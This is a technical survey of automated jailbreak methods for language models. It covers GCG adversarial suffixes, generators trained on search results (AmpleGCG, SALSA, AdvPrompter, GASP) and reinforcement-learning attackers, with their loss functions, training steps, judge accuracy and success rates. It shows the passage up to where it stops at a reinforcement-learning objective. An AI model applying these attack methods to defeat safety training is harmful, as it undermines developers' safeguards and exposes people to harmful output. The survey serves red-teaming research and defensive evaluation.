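# Models trained to write jailbreaks: how they work, how they scale, and how defenders respond

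## Jailbreaks, and what it means to train a model to write them

A large language model first learns from an enormous body of text, some of it harmful. At that stage it will continue almost anything a user types, including a request for help in hurting someone. Developers therefore add a second stage called safety training. In a common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer. The finished model answers ordinary questions and refuses dangerous ones, usually with a short apology. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its safety training should make it refuse.

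Safety training makes a model harder to attack but does not prevent every attack. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Larger RLHF models were harder to break, but the other types they tested showed no such trend. At the time, people did most red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, by writing attacks by hand, which is slow.

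An attacker can automate writing jailbreaks in two ways. One is per-prompt optimization, which runs a new search for each harmful request. The other is to train a second language model, the attacker model, to write an attack on the target model for any request. Training the attacker model takes a lot of compute, but each attack it then writes takes little.

A prompt injection is a related attack on AI agents. Someone hides an instruction in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the instruction diverts the agent from its user's task. The user is normally the victim of an injection, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. Both attacks require finding text that makes a model produce an output the attacker has chosen, so many of the same methods work for both.

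### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of the search depends on how much access the attacker has to the target model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would change the output. With grey-box access, the attacker sees only the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's text answers, as is usually the case with commercial chatbots.

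An attacker's access to a model can differ between developing an attack and using it. For example, an attacker may develop a prompt on an open model and then try it on a closed one, hoping that it transfers, meaning that it works on a model it was not developed on. Similarly, a trained attacker model may need the target's probabilities throughout training but nothing from the target afterwards.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

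A single experiment can produce thousands of answers, too many for experts to read, so researchers use an automatic judge to decide whether the jailbreaks worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge reports success.

The simplest judge is a keyword match, which counts an attack as a success if the answer contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) gives one such list of about thirty phrases, which includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". This method would count full instructions as a refusal if they ended with a warning that the act is illegal, and would count a page of nonsense as a jailbreak if it contained none of the listed phrases.

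Judges make both kinds of error in practice. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer that its keyword judge scored as a failed attack, although the answer only opened with an apology and then gave the harmful details. Another answer was scored as a success, although the attack had changed the meaning of the request and the reply was harmless. On a set of 100 labelled examples in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the judge from the best-known search method (described below) wrongly counted 23% of the failed attacks as successes. A classifier built on BERT, an older and smaller language model, missed 74% of the real jailbreaks.

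False positives inflate the measured attack success rate (ASR) most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose an attack works on 10% of requests and the judge catches every success. If the judge also counts 23% of the failures as successes, the measured ASR is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.23, or about 31%.

Most recent work replaces keyword judges with a grading model, either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model given scoring instructions. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) dropped keyword judges after they often misjudged responses in pilot runs. In its two comparisons, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark agreed with human labels 82% and 90% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 81% and 85% of the time.

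A grader's accuracy depends on its design as well as the model inside it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on the same human-labelled answers, using the same underlying language model for the five that need one. JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate at 92.3%, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. StrongREJECT, which checks for refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, was 89.5% accurate.

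JADES's developers also built that test set, which might have favoured JADES, but it also led on a second set from another group. The second set held 330 answers, with outright refusals removed, and people had marked only 73 of them as successes. A judge that rejected every answer would therefore have scored 78%. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, scored 85.5%, but more than a third of the answers it passed were failures.

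Changing the judge can also change which attack looks best. When Paulus and colleagues rescored their results with StrongREJECT, most rates fell, and they concluded that the order of the methods stayed the same. The order did hold for ten attempts per request. But for a single attempt on the model Mistral-7B, the search method that came last of three under keyword matching, at 46.2%, came first under StrongREJECT, at 41.4%.

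### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced that search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Later work treats it as the standard per-prompt optimization. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a short run of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) chosen to make the target comply.

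A search needs a quantity to improve. One candidate is the probability of a complete harmful answer, but a request has many acceptable answers, and a target text written for one request is useless for the next. GCG aims only at the opening. If x is the whole input, suffix included, and y* is an affirmative first line that agrees to the request and restates it, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(y* | x)

A low loss means that the target is likely to begin by agreeing, and a model that begins by agreeing tends to go on to comply. The objective includes a restatement of the request because, if it were only "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless.

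Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot slide smoothly downhill as it could with the pixels of an image. GCG proceeds by swaps:

1. Append a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens to the request.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for each of the 20 positions, which replacement tokens would lower the loss most, and keep the best 256 for each.
3. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from those lists and run the target on every one to get its true loss.
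4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss and return to step 2, for 500 rounds.

The third step is necessary because the gradient gives only a straight-line approximation, which is often inaccurate when one token is replaced with another. This step also takes most of the computation, since 500 rounds of 512 trials make 256,000 trial suffixes for one attack. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, differs mainly in choosing a single position to change before each round. With the same number of trials, Zou and colleagues found suffixes for 56% of individual requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained open model from 2023, compared with 45% for AutoPrompt.

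GCG can also look for a universal suffix, a single text meant to work on many requests, by adding up the losses over a set of them. A suffix fitted to 25 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84% of 100 new ones. Other groups measured much lower rates on the same model. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) reports 23% on one set of requests and 39% on another, and Paulus and colleagues measured 1%. The requests and the judges differed between these studies, and probably the surrounding prompts too. It seems unwise to compare ASRs from different papers unless the whole set-up matches.

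GCG is dated but still works on models without special protection. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), it succeeded on 97% of requests against Phi 4 Mini, 96% against Qwen 2.5 7B and 70% against Llama 3 8B. It succeeded on 20%, 8% and 1% against three versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it resists them.

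GCG has two other weaknesses. Its suffixes are gibberish, so a filter can catch them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Paulus and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 90,000 for GCG's suffixes on Vicuna-7B, another open model from 2023, and 12 for those of their own attacker model. GCG also has to run a new search for each request, which took about 20 minutes in their tests.

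### From one suffix to a function

The same paper sets out three optimization problems, and everything that follows is about the third. Here x is the request, q is the suffix, and y is the affirmative response the attacker wants. The loss L(x, q, y) has two parts. One is GCG's loss with extra weight on the first few words of y, because the rest of the response depends on them. The other is a penalty on suffixes that are improbable under an ordinary language model, which pushes the search toward readable text.

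- **Individual prompt optimization:** find the q that minimizes L(x, q, y) for one request.
- **Universal prompt optimization:** find the single q that minimizes the sum of L(x, q, y) over a set of requests.
- **AdvPrompter optimization:** find the parameters θ of a model q_θ that minimize the sum of L(x, q_θ(x), y) over a set of requests.

Individual optimization starts a new search for each request. A universal suffix takes one long search to find and can then be reused, but the same words must work after a request about fraud and a request about explosives. The attacker can instead train a model to map each request to a suffix. Once trained well, the model can be applied to requests outside its training set in the time it takes to generate a line of text, which Paulus and colleagues put at one to two seconds.

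A universal suffix is a special case of such a function, one that ignores its input. In theory, the best function therefore does at least as well on the training requests as the best fixed suffix. But training does not always find the best function, and this guarantee does not extend to new requests. On unseen requests to Vicuna-7B, with one attempt each, a fixed suffix from the search method AutoDAN succeeded 63.2% of the time and the trained model AdvPrompter 33.4%. With ten attempts, AdvPrompter was slightly ahead, 87.5% to 84.9%.

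### Amortized optimization

Training a model to output solutions to optimization problems is an old idea called amortized optimization. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes families of problems in which a context x determines an objective f(y; x), and the task is to find the y that minimizes it. A conventional solver treats each x as a new problem, while an amortized method uses what the problems have in common to train a model ŷ_θ(x) that predicts the answer directly. The word "amortized" comes from accounting, where it means spreading out a cost, and it entered this field through variational inference, a branch of statistics that solves a small optimization problem for every data point. In one of Amos's examples, a trained model handles a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch takes 8 seconds.

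Amos distinguishes two ways to train the model. Objective-based training minimizes the average of f(ŷ_θ(x); x), which updates the model using the objective's score for the model's own answer. Regression-based training minimizes the average distance between ŷ_θ(x) and a known solution y*(x), so the model learns to imitate answers that another solver has already found.

Training on the objective requires no solved examples and works on problems with many good answers, but it can converge to a mediocre answer and usually needs gradients of f. Imitation does not need access to f during training, but it does need solutions in advance, and it can fail when a problem has more than one solution, because the average of two good answers may be a bad one.

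Jailbreaks fit this scheme imperfectly, because in the tutorial y is a list of continuous numbers, while a prompt is a string of tokens. A gradient does not pass cleanly through the choice of a token, so training on the objective requires an indirect method such as reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished prompt.

The problem of multiple solutions is also severe. When Liao and Sun kept every candidate that GCG tried on Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found on average more than 12,000 working suffixes for each request where the attack succeeded. A language model handles this better than a model that outputs a single point, because it learns a probability distribution over texts and can assign probability to many suffixes.

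*AmpleGCG* is a clear case of imitation. It runs GCG, keeps the suffixes that pass both a keyword judge and a grading model, and trains a language model on the resulting pairs of request and suffix. AdvPrompter is harder to classify. Paulus and colleagues call their method objective-based, which accurately describes the problem they pose, but each training update fits the attacker to suffixes that a search has just found.

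### Where the idea came from

Trained attackers appeared first in computer vision, where the attack is a slight change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network to take in an image and output an altered one, with one loss to keep the two images close and another to push the classifier toward a chosen wrong label. One such network fooled its training target, a digit classifier, 82.5% of the time, but it fooled four other digit classifiers only 8% to 29% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a second network that learned to tell altered images from real ones, which forced the alterations to look natural. Their system, AdvGAN, produced 1,000 adversarial images in under a hundredth of a second, while optimization took more than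 three hours. The paper calls the setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacking network needed the target classifier only during training.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to text. One language model wrote questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive replies. Without extra training, the first model wrote half a million questions that drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%. A jailbreak writer has a harder job than this attacker, because it must get an answer to one particular request, whereas this attacker could ask anything that might provoke a bad reply.

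### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker who can easily generate prompts can try many of them on the same request. Researchers therefore report ASR@k, the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds; ASR@1 is the ordinary attack success rate. Ten attempts require ten separate searches with a search method, but a trained attacker only has to be sampled ten times, which takes almost no extra compute.

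The quantity underneath is the per-sample success chance, α: the probability that one attack drawn from a given attacker succeeds on a given request and target. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − α)^k, so the chance of at least one success, as *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* sets it out, is

1 − (1 − α)^k

An attacker that succeeds one time in twenty (α = 0.05) has a 92% chance of getting through within 50 attempts.

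| α | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

For small α, an attacker needs roughly 3/α attempts for a 95% chance of success. A defence that cuts α tenfold therefore forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts, which is a serious obstacle if the provider limits or monitors repeated attempts and a minor one otherwise. Repeating a request with a fixed suffix doesn't help against a target that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because α for each request is then either 0 or 1.

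The formula holds for one request at a time, and α varies from request to request. AdvPrompter's ASR@1 of 33.4% on Vicuna-7B is an average across requests. If every request had exactly that α, ten attempts would succeed on 98% of them, but the measured figure was 87.5%. Some requests succeed within a few attempts, while others have an α near zero and still fail after many, so extrapolating from an average ASR@1 overstates what more attempts will achieve.

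Judging errors, by contrast, inflate the measured success rate, because every extra attempt is another chance for a false positive. Mu measured a 5.8% false positive rate for JADES, the best of the six judges. If errors were independent, a judge with that rate would mark at least one attempt as a success for 45% of requests after ten attempts and 95% after fifty, even if the attacker never truly succeeded. Errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the real inflation smaller. Even so, a judge that is good enough for ASR@1 may be far too lenient for ASR@50.

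## Generators trained on attacks that a search has found

The most direct way to train an attacker model is to have it imitate attacks that a search has found. What the model learns depends on what the search found and which attempts the researchers kept. GCG keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss for each request, and Liao and Sun found that this discards most of the suffixes that work.

### Low loss without a jailbreak

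GCG's loss adds up the improbability of every token in an affirmative opening line. The program gives the target model the correct earlier tokens at each position, so it scores the fifth token as if the target had already written the first four. In a real attack, the target has to generate those tokens itself. If its first token begins a refusal, it will usually go on refusing, however probable the rest of the affirmative line would have been after a correct first token.

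Suppose the opening line has 20 tokens. With suffix A, the target gives the first token a probability of 5% and every later token 99%, for a loss of about 3.2. With suffix B, it gives every token 80%, for a loss of about 4.5. GCG would choose A for its lower loss, even though A will nearly always meet a refusal and B will usually get the target to start by agreeing.

Liao and Sun saw this pattern in low-loss suffixes that had failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The wanted token ranked at or near the top of the target model's predictions at every position except the first. They tried giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss, but many low-loss suffixes still failed, so they tested every candidate on the target model instead of choosing by loss.

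In a pilot with 30 requests, ordinary GCG succeeded on 20% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, and testing every candidate raised this to 77%. For universal suffixes, only the best candidate from each round was kept, and the rate rose from 23% to 83%. Against Vicuna-7B, the rate rose from 93% to 100% in both cases.

Each pair of numbers compares one attempt per request with many. A full run on Llama-2-7B-Chat had 1,000 rounds of 256 candidates, so the 77% is the share of requests for which at least one of up to 256,000 suffixes worked. The pilot shows that working suffixes are common among those GCG rejects, but it does not give an attacker a way to identify one without trying them on the target.

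### From rejected candidates to a generator

Liao and Sun used the rejects as training data for AmpleGCG, which they built in four steps:

1. **Overgenerate.** Run GCG separately on 445 requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and store every candidate.
2. **Filter.** Try the candidates on the target and keep those that pass both a keyword judge and Beaver-Cost, a model trained to score how harmful an answer is. On 127 requests, nothing worked against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The other 318 became the training requests.
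3. **Sample.** Take up to 200 working suffixes per request. Candidates from the same round differ by only one token, so they sorted the suffixes into 100 bands by loss and drew from each band to get more variety.
4. **Fine-tune.** Train the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, to write a suffix when given a request. For the attacker aimed at Llama-2-7B-Chat, this step used 58,111 pairs of request and suffix.

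AmpleGCG generates many different suffixes using group beam search, which builds several continuations in parallel and penalizes those that resemble each other. The researchers tested the model on 100 AdvBench requests that it had not seen in training.

| Method, against Llama-2-7B-Chat | Suffixes per request | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate search per request | 1 | 1% |
| GCG, separate search, all candidates | about 192,000 | 16% |
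| GCG, universal suffix | 1 | 39% |
| GCG, universal suffixes from every round | 257 | 94% |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% |
| AmpleGCG | 100 | 93% |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% |
| AmpleGCG | 1,000 | 100% |

The separate searches look worse here than in the pilot, largely because of how Liao and Sun chose the test requests. They drew 56 of the 100 requests from the 127 on which those searches had already failed, so all 16 successes came from the other 44.

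AmpleGCG broke 96% of the 56 hard requests with 100 samples and all of them with 1,000. But the 257 universal suffixes broke 80% of the same requests without a generator. So the separate searches had failed on most of these requests because they missed suffixes that worked, not because the requests were unusually well defended.

MaliciousInstruct was a better test of the generator because its 100 requests are unlike the ones the generator had trained on. They are phrased as questions and include kinds of harm that AdvBench lacks. AmpleGCG succeeded on 90% of them with 100 samples and 99% with 200, compared with 80% for the 257 universal suffixes.

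### Cleaner training data

The generator imitates whatever the filter lets through, so if the judge passes harmless answers, the generator learns to write suffixes that produce them. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *AmpleGCG-Plus* that Beaver-Cost often passed answers that did not refuse but had nothing harmful in them. They switched to the stricter HarmBench classifier and trained on every suffix that survived the filter, about 100 times as many as before.

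With 100 samples per request, using all the data raised ASR from 93% to 96%, and the stricter filter raised it to 99% despite removing about 1.6 million training pairs. But the validation set had only 50 requests, so each gain amounts to one or two requests.

Pretraining had a larger effect. The same network, trained from random starting weights, reached 78% on the sampled data and 74% on all of it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that learning ordinary language helps the model group similar requests and match each group to suitable suffixes, even though the suffixes are gibberish. I think the 78% is as important as the benefit from pretraining, because it shows that a network trained only on these pairs could still write working attacks for most requests.

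To reduce false positives, the final test counted an attack as successful only if Beaver-Cost and the HarmBench classifier agreed. On the AdvBench test with 200 samples, AmpleGCG scored 90% and AmpleGCG-Plus 95%, whereas both scored 99% under Beaver-Cost alone. The gap was wider on MaliciousInstruct with 100 samples, where AmpleGCG scored 79% and AmpleGCG-Plus 96%. This comparison somewhat favours AmpleGCG-Plus, because one of the two judges was also used to select its training data.

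Kumar and colleagues also tested AmpleGCG-Plus on a model defended by circuit breakers, which train a model to divert its internal activity when that activity starts to resemble the production of harmful text. With 200 samples per request, the generator succeeded on none of the 100 test requests and on 10 of the 520 in AdvBench as a whole. It found 65 working suffixes for those 10 requests, 43 of them absent from its training data. Kumar and colleagues had trained the generator on the undefended model and did not retrain it on the defended one, so the result tells us little about an attacker who adapts to circuit breakers.

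### How a generator can beat its own training data

AmpleGCG imitates the output of a search, yet it succeeded on requests where that search had failed. This can happen in at least three ways.

Generators can apply attacks found for one request to another. Each GCG run starts from an arbitrary string, works on a single request and may get stuck. The universal suffixes had an 80% success rate on the hard requests, which shows that suffixes found for other requests often work on these too. A generator trained on 318 requests can reuse what those runs found.

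Filtering also helps. Most of GCG's candidates fail, but the training set contains only the successes, so a model that imitated it perfectly would be imitating only the successful part of the search.

The third reason is variety. The 192,000 candidates from one GCG run all descend from a single starting string, and many are near copies of each other, so if one fails, those similar to it probably fail too. A few hundred dissimilar suffixes can therefore cover more possibilities than a much larger number of similar ones.

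Differences in the number of suffixes sampled confound all these results. The headline comparison, 99% for AmpleGCG against 1% for GCG, gives AmpleGCG 200 attempts and GCG one. With 257 attempts each, AmpleGCG reaches 99% and the universal suffixes reach 94%, a difference of five requests out of 100.

For each request they broke, about 30 of the 257 universal suffixes worked, compared with about 12 of AmpleGCG's 257. The average universal suffix was therefore more likely to succeed on a given try, at roughly 12% against 5%. AmpleGCG still broke more requests because its successes were spread more evenly across them.

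The choice of decoding method shows the same trade-off, in which a generator can produce more working suffixes per broken request while breaking fewer requests. With 200 samples, beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs, gave about 32 working suffixes per broken request and an ASR of 94%. Group beam search gave 11 and an ASR of 99%.

Trying stored suffixes from the generator's training set on the new requests, with as many attempts as the generator gets, would isolate the generator's contribution. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) ran this control in *SALSA* on a much simpler generator that never sees the request.

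SALSA is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. An encoder turns each suffix s into a probability distribution over a vector of numbers z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the suffix from z. Training maximizes

E[log p(s | z)] − β KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the encoder when its distribution q(z | s) strays from a standard normal distribution p(z). After training, the attacker discards the encoder, draws random vectors from p(z), and decodes each one into a suffix.

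The training data were 1,686 GCG suffixes from a public collection, found on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. Rajput and Subramanyam pooled suffixes from three model families so that patterns common to all three would outweigh the quirks of any one model's safety training. But about three quarters of the suffixes came from Gemma.

SALSA's success against Llama-2-13B-Chat, which was not the source of any of those suffixes, depended almost entirely on repeated sampling. It succeeded on 5% of requests with one sample, 48% with 15, 84% with 50 and 96% with 100. If each sample had an independent 5% chance of success on every request, the last three rates would be 54%, 92% and 99%. The measured rates are only slightly lower, so the chance of success seems to have been fairly even across requests.

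A version of AmpleGCG-Plus trained on suffixes found on Llama-2-13B-Chat itself scored 99% with 100 samples, and both generators reached 100% on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. So for gibberish suffixes on these older models, reading the request adds little if the attacker can make 100 attempts. AmpleGCG did beat the universal suffixes on MaliciousInstruct, which suggests that reading the request helps, but its suffixes were also more varied, and the comparison did not separate the two effects.

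Rajput and Subramanyam also report 100% on three newer models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B. They ran no other method on these models, so it is unclear how much the generator contributed. The scores may also depend on the judge. SALSA's score against Llama-2-13B-Chat on MaliciousInstruct was 97% under the HarmBench classifier and 85% under a different safety model.

The control used GPT-4o, the only target hard enough to separate the methods. A hundred suffixes drawn at random from the training set succeeded on 32% of requests, and a hundred from the generator succeeded on 45%, so the stored suffixes alone achieved most of the generator's success rate. With 100 requests in each condition, the 95% confidence intervals are 24–42% and 36–55%, and a simple test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.06. This is some, but not strong, evidence that the generator improves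 on its training data.

Rajput and Subramanyam also offer a theoretical argument for why a generator should stay about as good as its data. Let J(s) be the share of requests on which suffix s works, and let Succ(p) be the average of J(s) over suffixes drawn from a distribution p. For the generator p_θ and the training data p_A,

|Succ(p_θ) − Succ(p_A)| ≤ TV(p_θ, p_A)

Here TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The inequality is correct, but it limits how much better the generator can do than its data as well as how much worse. A generator that copied its data perfectly would do exactly as well as the data. If the generator writes only new suffixes, the distance is 1 and the inequality allows any result.

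They also argue that a generator that had only memorized its training set could at best match random draws from it, but such a generator would beat random draws if it reproduced the better suffixes more often than the worse ones.

### Training the generator and the search together

AmpleGCG, AmpleGCG-Plus and SALSA all learn from a fixed collection of attacks. AdvPrompter instead makes new training data as it goes, and its search uses the current generator. For a request x, a suffix q and an affirmative response y, the two-part loss that Paulus and colleagues minimize is, in full,

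L(x, q, y) = −Σ (1/t) log p_target(y_t | x, q, y_<t) − λ Σ log p_base(q_t | x, q_<t)

The opening tokens of the response get weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The second sum is the readability term, and λ sets how much it matters. Training then alternates between two steps:

- **Search:** for each request, look for a suffix q with a low L(x, q, y), adding a further penalty if q is improbable under the current generator.
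- **Fine-tune:** adjust the generator so that it gives the suffixes from the search a higher probability.

The search should find attacks that are better than the generator's own output, and the additional penalty keeps them similar enough to that output for the generator to learn to write them.

The search builds a suffix one token at a time. The generator proposes 48 possible next tokens, the program tries each on the target and computes the loss, and the search carries forward four promising partial suffixes, chosen partly at random. It stops at 30 tokens. The suffixes go into a store that prioritizes those that jailbroke the target, and the generator trains on samples from the store. The whole process makes ten passes over the training requests.

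GCG uses gradients to shortlist candidate tokens, whereas AdvPrompter uses its generator. It needs only the probability that the target assigns to the affirmative response, so grey-box access is enough. Paulus and colleagues argue that gradients would add little, partly because requiring readable text already rules out most tokens. The gradient-based search AutoDAN tries about 2,048 candidates for each token, over 40 times as many as AdvPrompter.

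Early in training, the generator's proposals are poor and the search finds worse suffixes than AutoDAN does. The search improves as the generator does, and eventually matches or passes AutoDAN. Paulus and colleagues also used the trained generator inside AutoDAN to propose candidates in place of the gradients. This combination was about ten times faster than AutoDAN alone and succeeded at least as often. An attacker can therefore use a generator either to replace a per-prompt search or to speed it up.

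The table gives ASR@10 and ASR@1 on unseen AdvBench requests, as scored by a keyword judge.

| Target | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter with a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.5% / 33.4% | 85.6% / 35.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.5% / 19.5% | 74.7% / 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% / 54.3% | 95.9% / 58.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 98.1% / 78.8% | 98.3% / 79.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.7% / 1.0% | 46.1% / 12.5% |

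For the warm start, they first ran the search against Vicuna-13B and fine-tuned the generator on the suffixes it found, then trained the generator as usual against the real target. This made little difference on most models but raised ASR@10 sixfold on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the most resistant of them.

Without a warm start, AdvPrompter probably did poorly because the search had found too few working suffixes for the generator to learn from. It scored only 17.6% in ten attempts even on the Llama-2 requests it had trained on, so carrying attacks over to new requests was not the main problem. With the warm start, it scored 48.4% on training requests and 46.1% on new ones.

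The suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat were also less readable. Their average perplexity was 87, or 159 with the warm start, compared with 12 for Vicuna-7B. These figures are still hundreds of times lower than GCG's. Kumar and colleagues also found in their own tests that AdvPrompter's suffixes for this model could look unnatural.

Part of AdvPrompter's ASR@10 comes from trying varied suffixes rather than from training. When Paulus and colleagues sampled suffixes from the untrained base model, its success rate on Vicuna-7B also rose with the number of attempts, though it stayed below AdvPrompter's.

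Under StrongREJECT, AdvPrompter's scores fell to 72.8% and 22.7% on Vicuna-7B, and to 85.5% and 35.1% on Mistral-7B. The lower score in each pair is for a single attempt, and it fell by about a third on both models. StrongREJECT gives partial credit, so these are average scores rather than success rates.

### Learning from text answers alone

*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) replaces the probabilities that AdvPrompter needs with a judge that evaluates the target's answer, so it can train the generator with black-box access.

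They first had a language model without safety training write about 23 readable suffixes for each of 519 AdvBench requests, and trained the generator on three quarters of this data. The generator then goes through rounds of search and fine-tuning on the rest. For each request:

1. The generator writes a list of suffixes, and the program represents each one as a vector taken from the generator's last layer.
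2. The program tries a few suffixes on the target. A judge called GASPEval scores each answer on 21 questions about harmful content.
3. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses these scores to predict the score of every untried suffix, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It relies on nearby vectors having similar scores.
4. The program tries the suffix with the best combination of predicted score and uncertainty, updates the model, and repeats until it finds a strong attack or runs out of queries.

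This procedure is a form of Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for problems that allow few trials. The program converts each vector it chooses into the nearest suffix on the original list, although Basani and Zhang describe the procedure as a search through a continuous space. The search can therefore find the best of the generator's suffixes in fewer queries, but it cannot produce new ones.

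The fine-tuning step uses ORPO, a preference-training method that learns from comparisons. It raises the probability of the suffix that scored best for a request, both in absolute terms and relative to suffixes that scored worse. The generator therefore also learns from failed attacks, which AmpleGCG's filter discards.

GASP is not fully amortized, because its published procedure repeats the search for each new request, querying the target and returning the best suffix found. If the experiments followed that procedure, each reported attempt includes several earlier attempts that are not counted in the ASR.

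GASP's measured success varies widely with the judge. Basani and Zhang generated 100 new requests to differ from those in AdvBench and tested GASP on them. On three safety-trained models, ASR@10 was as follows.

| Target | Keyword judge | StrongREJECT | GASPEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 31% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 34% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 31% | 68% |

GASPEval, the judge that guided GASP's training, scores GASP about twice as high as StrongREJECT does. For AdvPrompter on the same requests, the two judges' scores were within four points of each other on all three models. One likely explanation is that GASP learned to produce answers that score well on GASPEval but aren't always useful to an attacker, so StrongREJECT's scores seem safer to rely on.

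Even by that measure, GASP did much better than AdvPrompter on the new requests, scoring 31% to AdvPrompter's 4% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. But Basani and Zhang had built that test set themselves, and GASP's lead disappeared on HarmBench, which neither group designed. With GASPEval as the judge, GASP scored 38% to AdvPrompter's 39% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 72% to AdvPrompter's 76% on Mistral-7B.

The same experiments show that a trained attacker can do much worse on unfamiliar requests. Under GASPEval, AdvPrompter's ASR@10 on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 51% on AdvBench, which supplied its training requests, 39% on HarmBench and 7% on the new set. A high score on held-out AdvBench requests is weak evidence about other requests, partly because many AdvBench requests cover the same topics. Basani and Zhang count more than 24 requests about bombs and 62 about fraud or theft.

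### What each design needs

The generators differ most in the access that their training requires and in the kind of text they write.

| Generator | Access needed to produce training attacks | Output | Source of training attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG and AmpleGCG-Plus | Weights of the target or a substitute | Gibberish | GCG, run before training |
| SALSA | Weights of substitute models | Gibberish | Stored GCG suffixes |
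| AdvPrompter | Output probabilities | Mostly readable | A search guided by the current generator |
| GASP | Text answers | Readable | The generator's own suffixes, ranked by a judge |

None of these generators needs more than the target model's text answers during an attack, and AmpleGCG, SALSA and AdvPrompter write their suffixes without any. Attackers trained only on open models worked far better on some closed models than on others.

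Generators that write readable attacks usually start from readable material. AdvPrompter starts as an ordinary language model and is penalized for improbable text, while GASP starts with suffixes that another model wrote. In a survey of 52 people, mostly students, 79% found GASP's prompts the easiest to read and 16% chose AdvPrompter's. The survey used only five prompts from each method, so it is stronger evidence for the broad contrast with GCG than for a difference between GASP and AdvPrompter.

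The designs also fail in different ways when the search is poor. AmpleGCG learns nothing from a request if GCG finds no working suffix for it, and a lenient filter fills its training set with false successes. GASP can only choose among suffixes that its generator already writes, so it depends heavily on the initial data and the judge. AdvPrompter's search builds each suffix token by token, so it can reach combinations that the generator would rarely write by itself, but it also makes little progress if almost nothing works at the start.

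AdvPrompter's warm start and SALSA get around this problem in a similar way, by taking their first attacks from models that are easier to break. So even if a search against a model finds nothing, its developer cannot assume the model is safe from trained attackers, because they may have learned from a search against another model.

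## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A generator that imitates a search can learn only after the search has found working attacks. Reinforcement learning needs no such examples. The attacker model writes prompts, a program scores the result of each one, and training raises the probability of the prompts that scored well. Perez and colleagues trained their 2022 attacker this way, using an algorithm called advantage actor-critic and a reward from the classifier that recognized offensive replies. Later work has mostly kept their loop:

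1. The program gives the attacker a request x, and the attacker writes a prompt q.
2. The target model answers with a text z.
3. A judge turns the answer into a number, the reward R(x, q, z), which is often 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. The program adjusts the attacker's parameters θ and starts again with the adjusted attacker.

Black-box access is enough for this loop, because the program uses nothing from the target except its answers.

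### The objective and its gradient

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, write the objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

J(θ) = E[R(x, q, z)] − β KL(π_θ(q | x) ‖ π_0(q | x))

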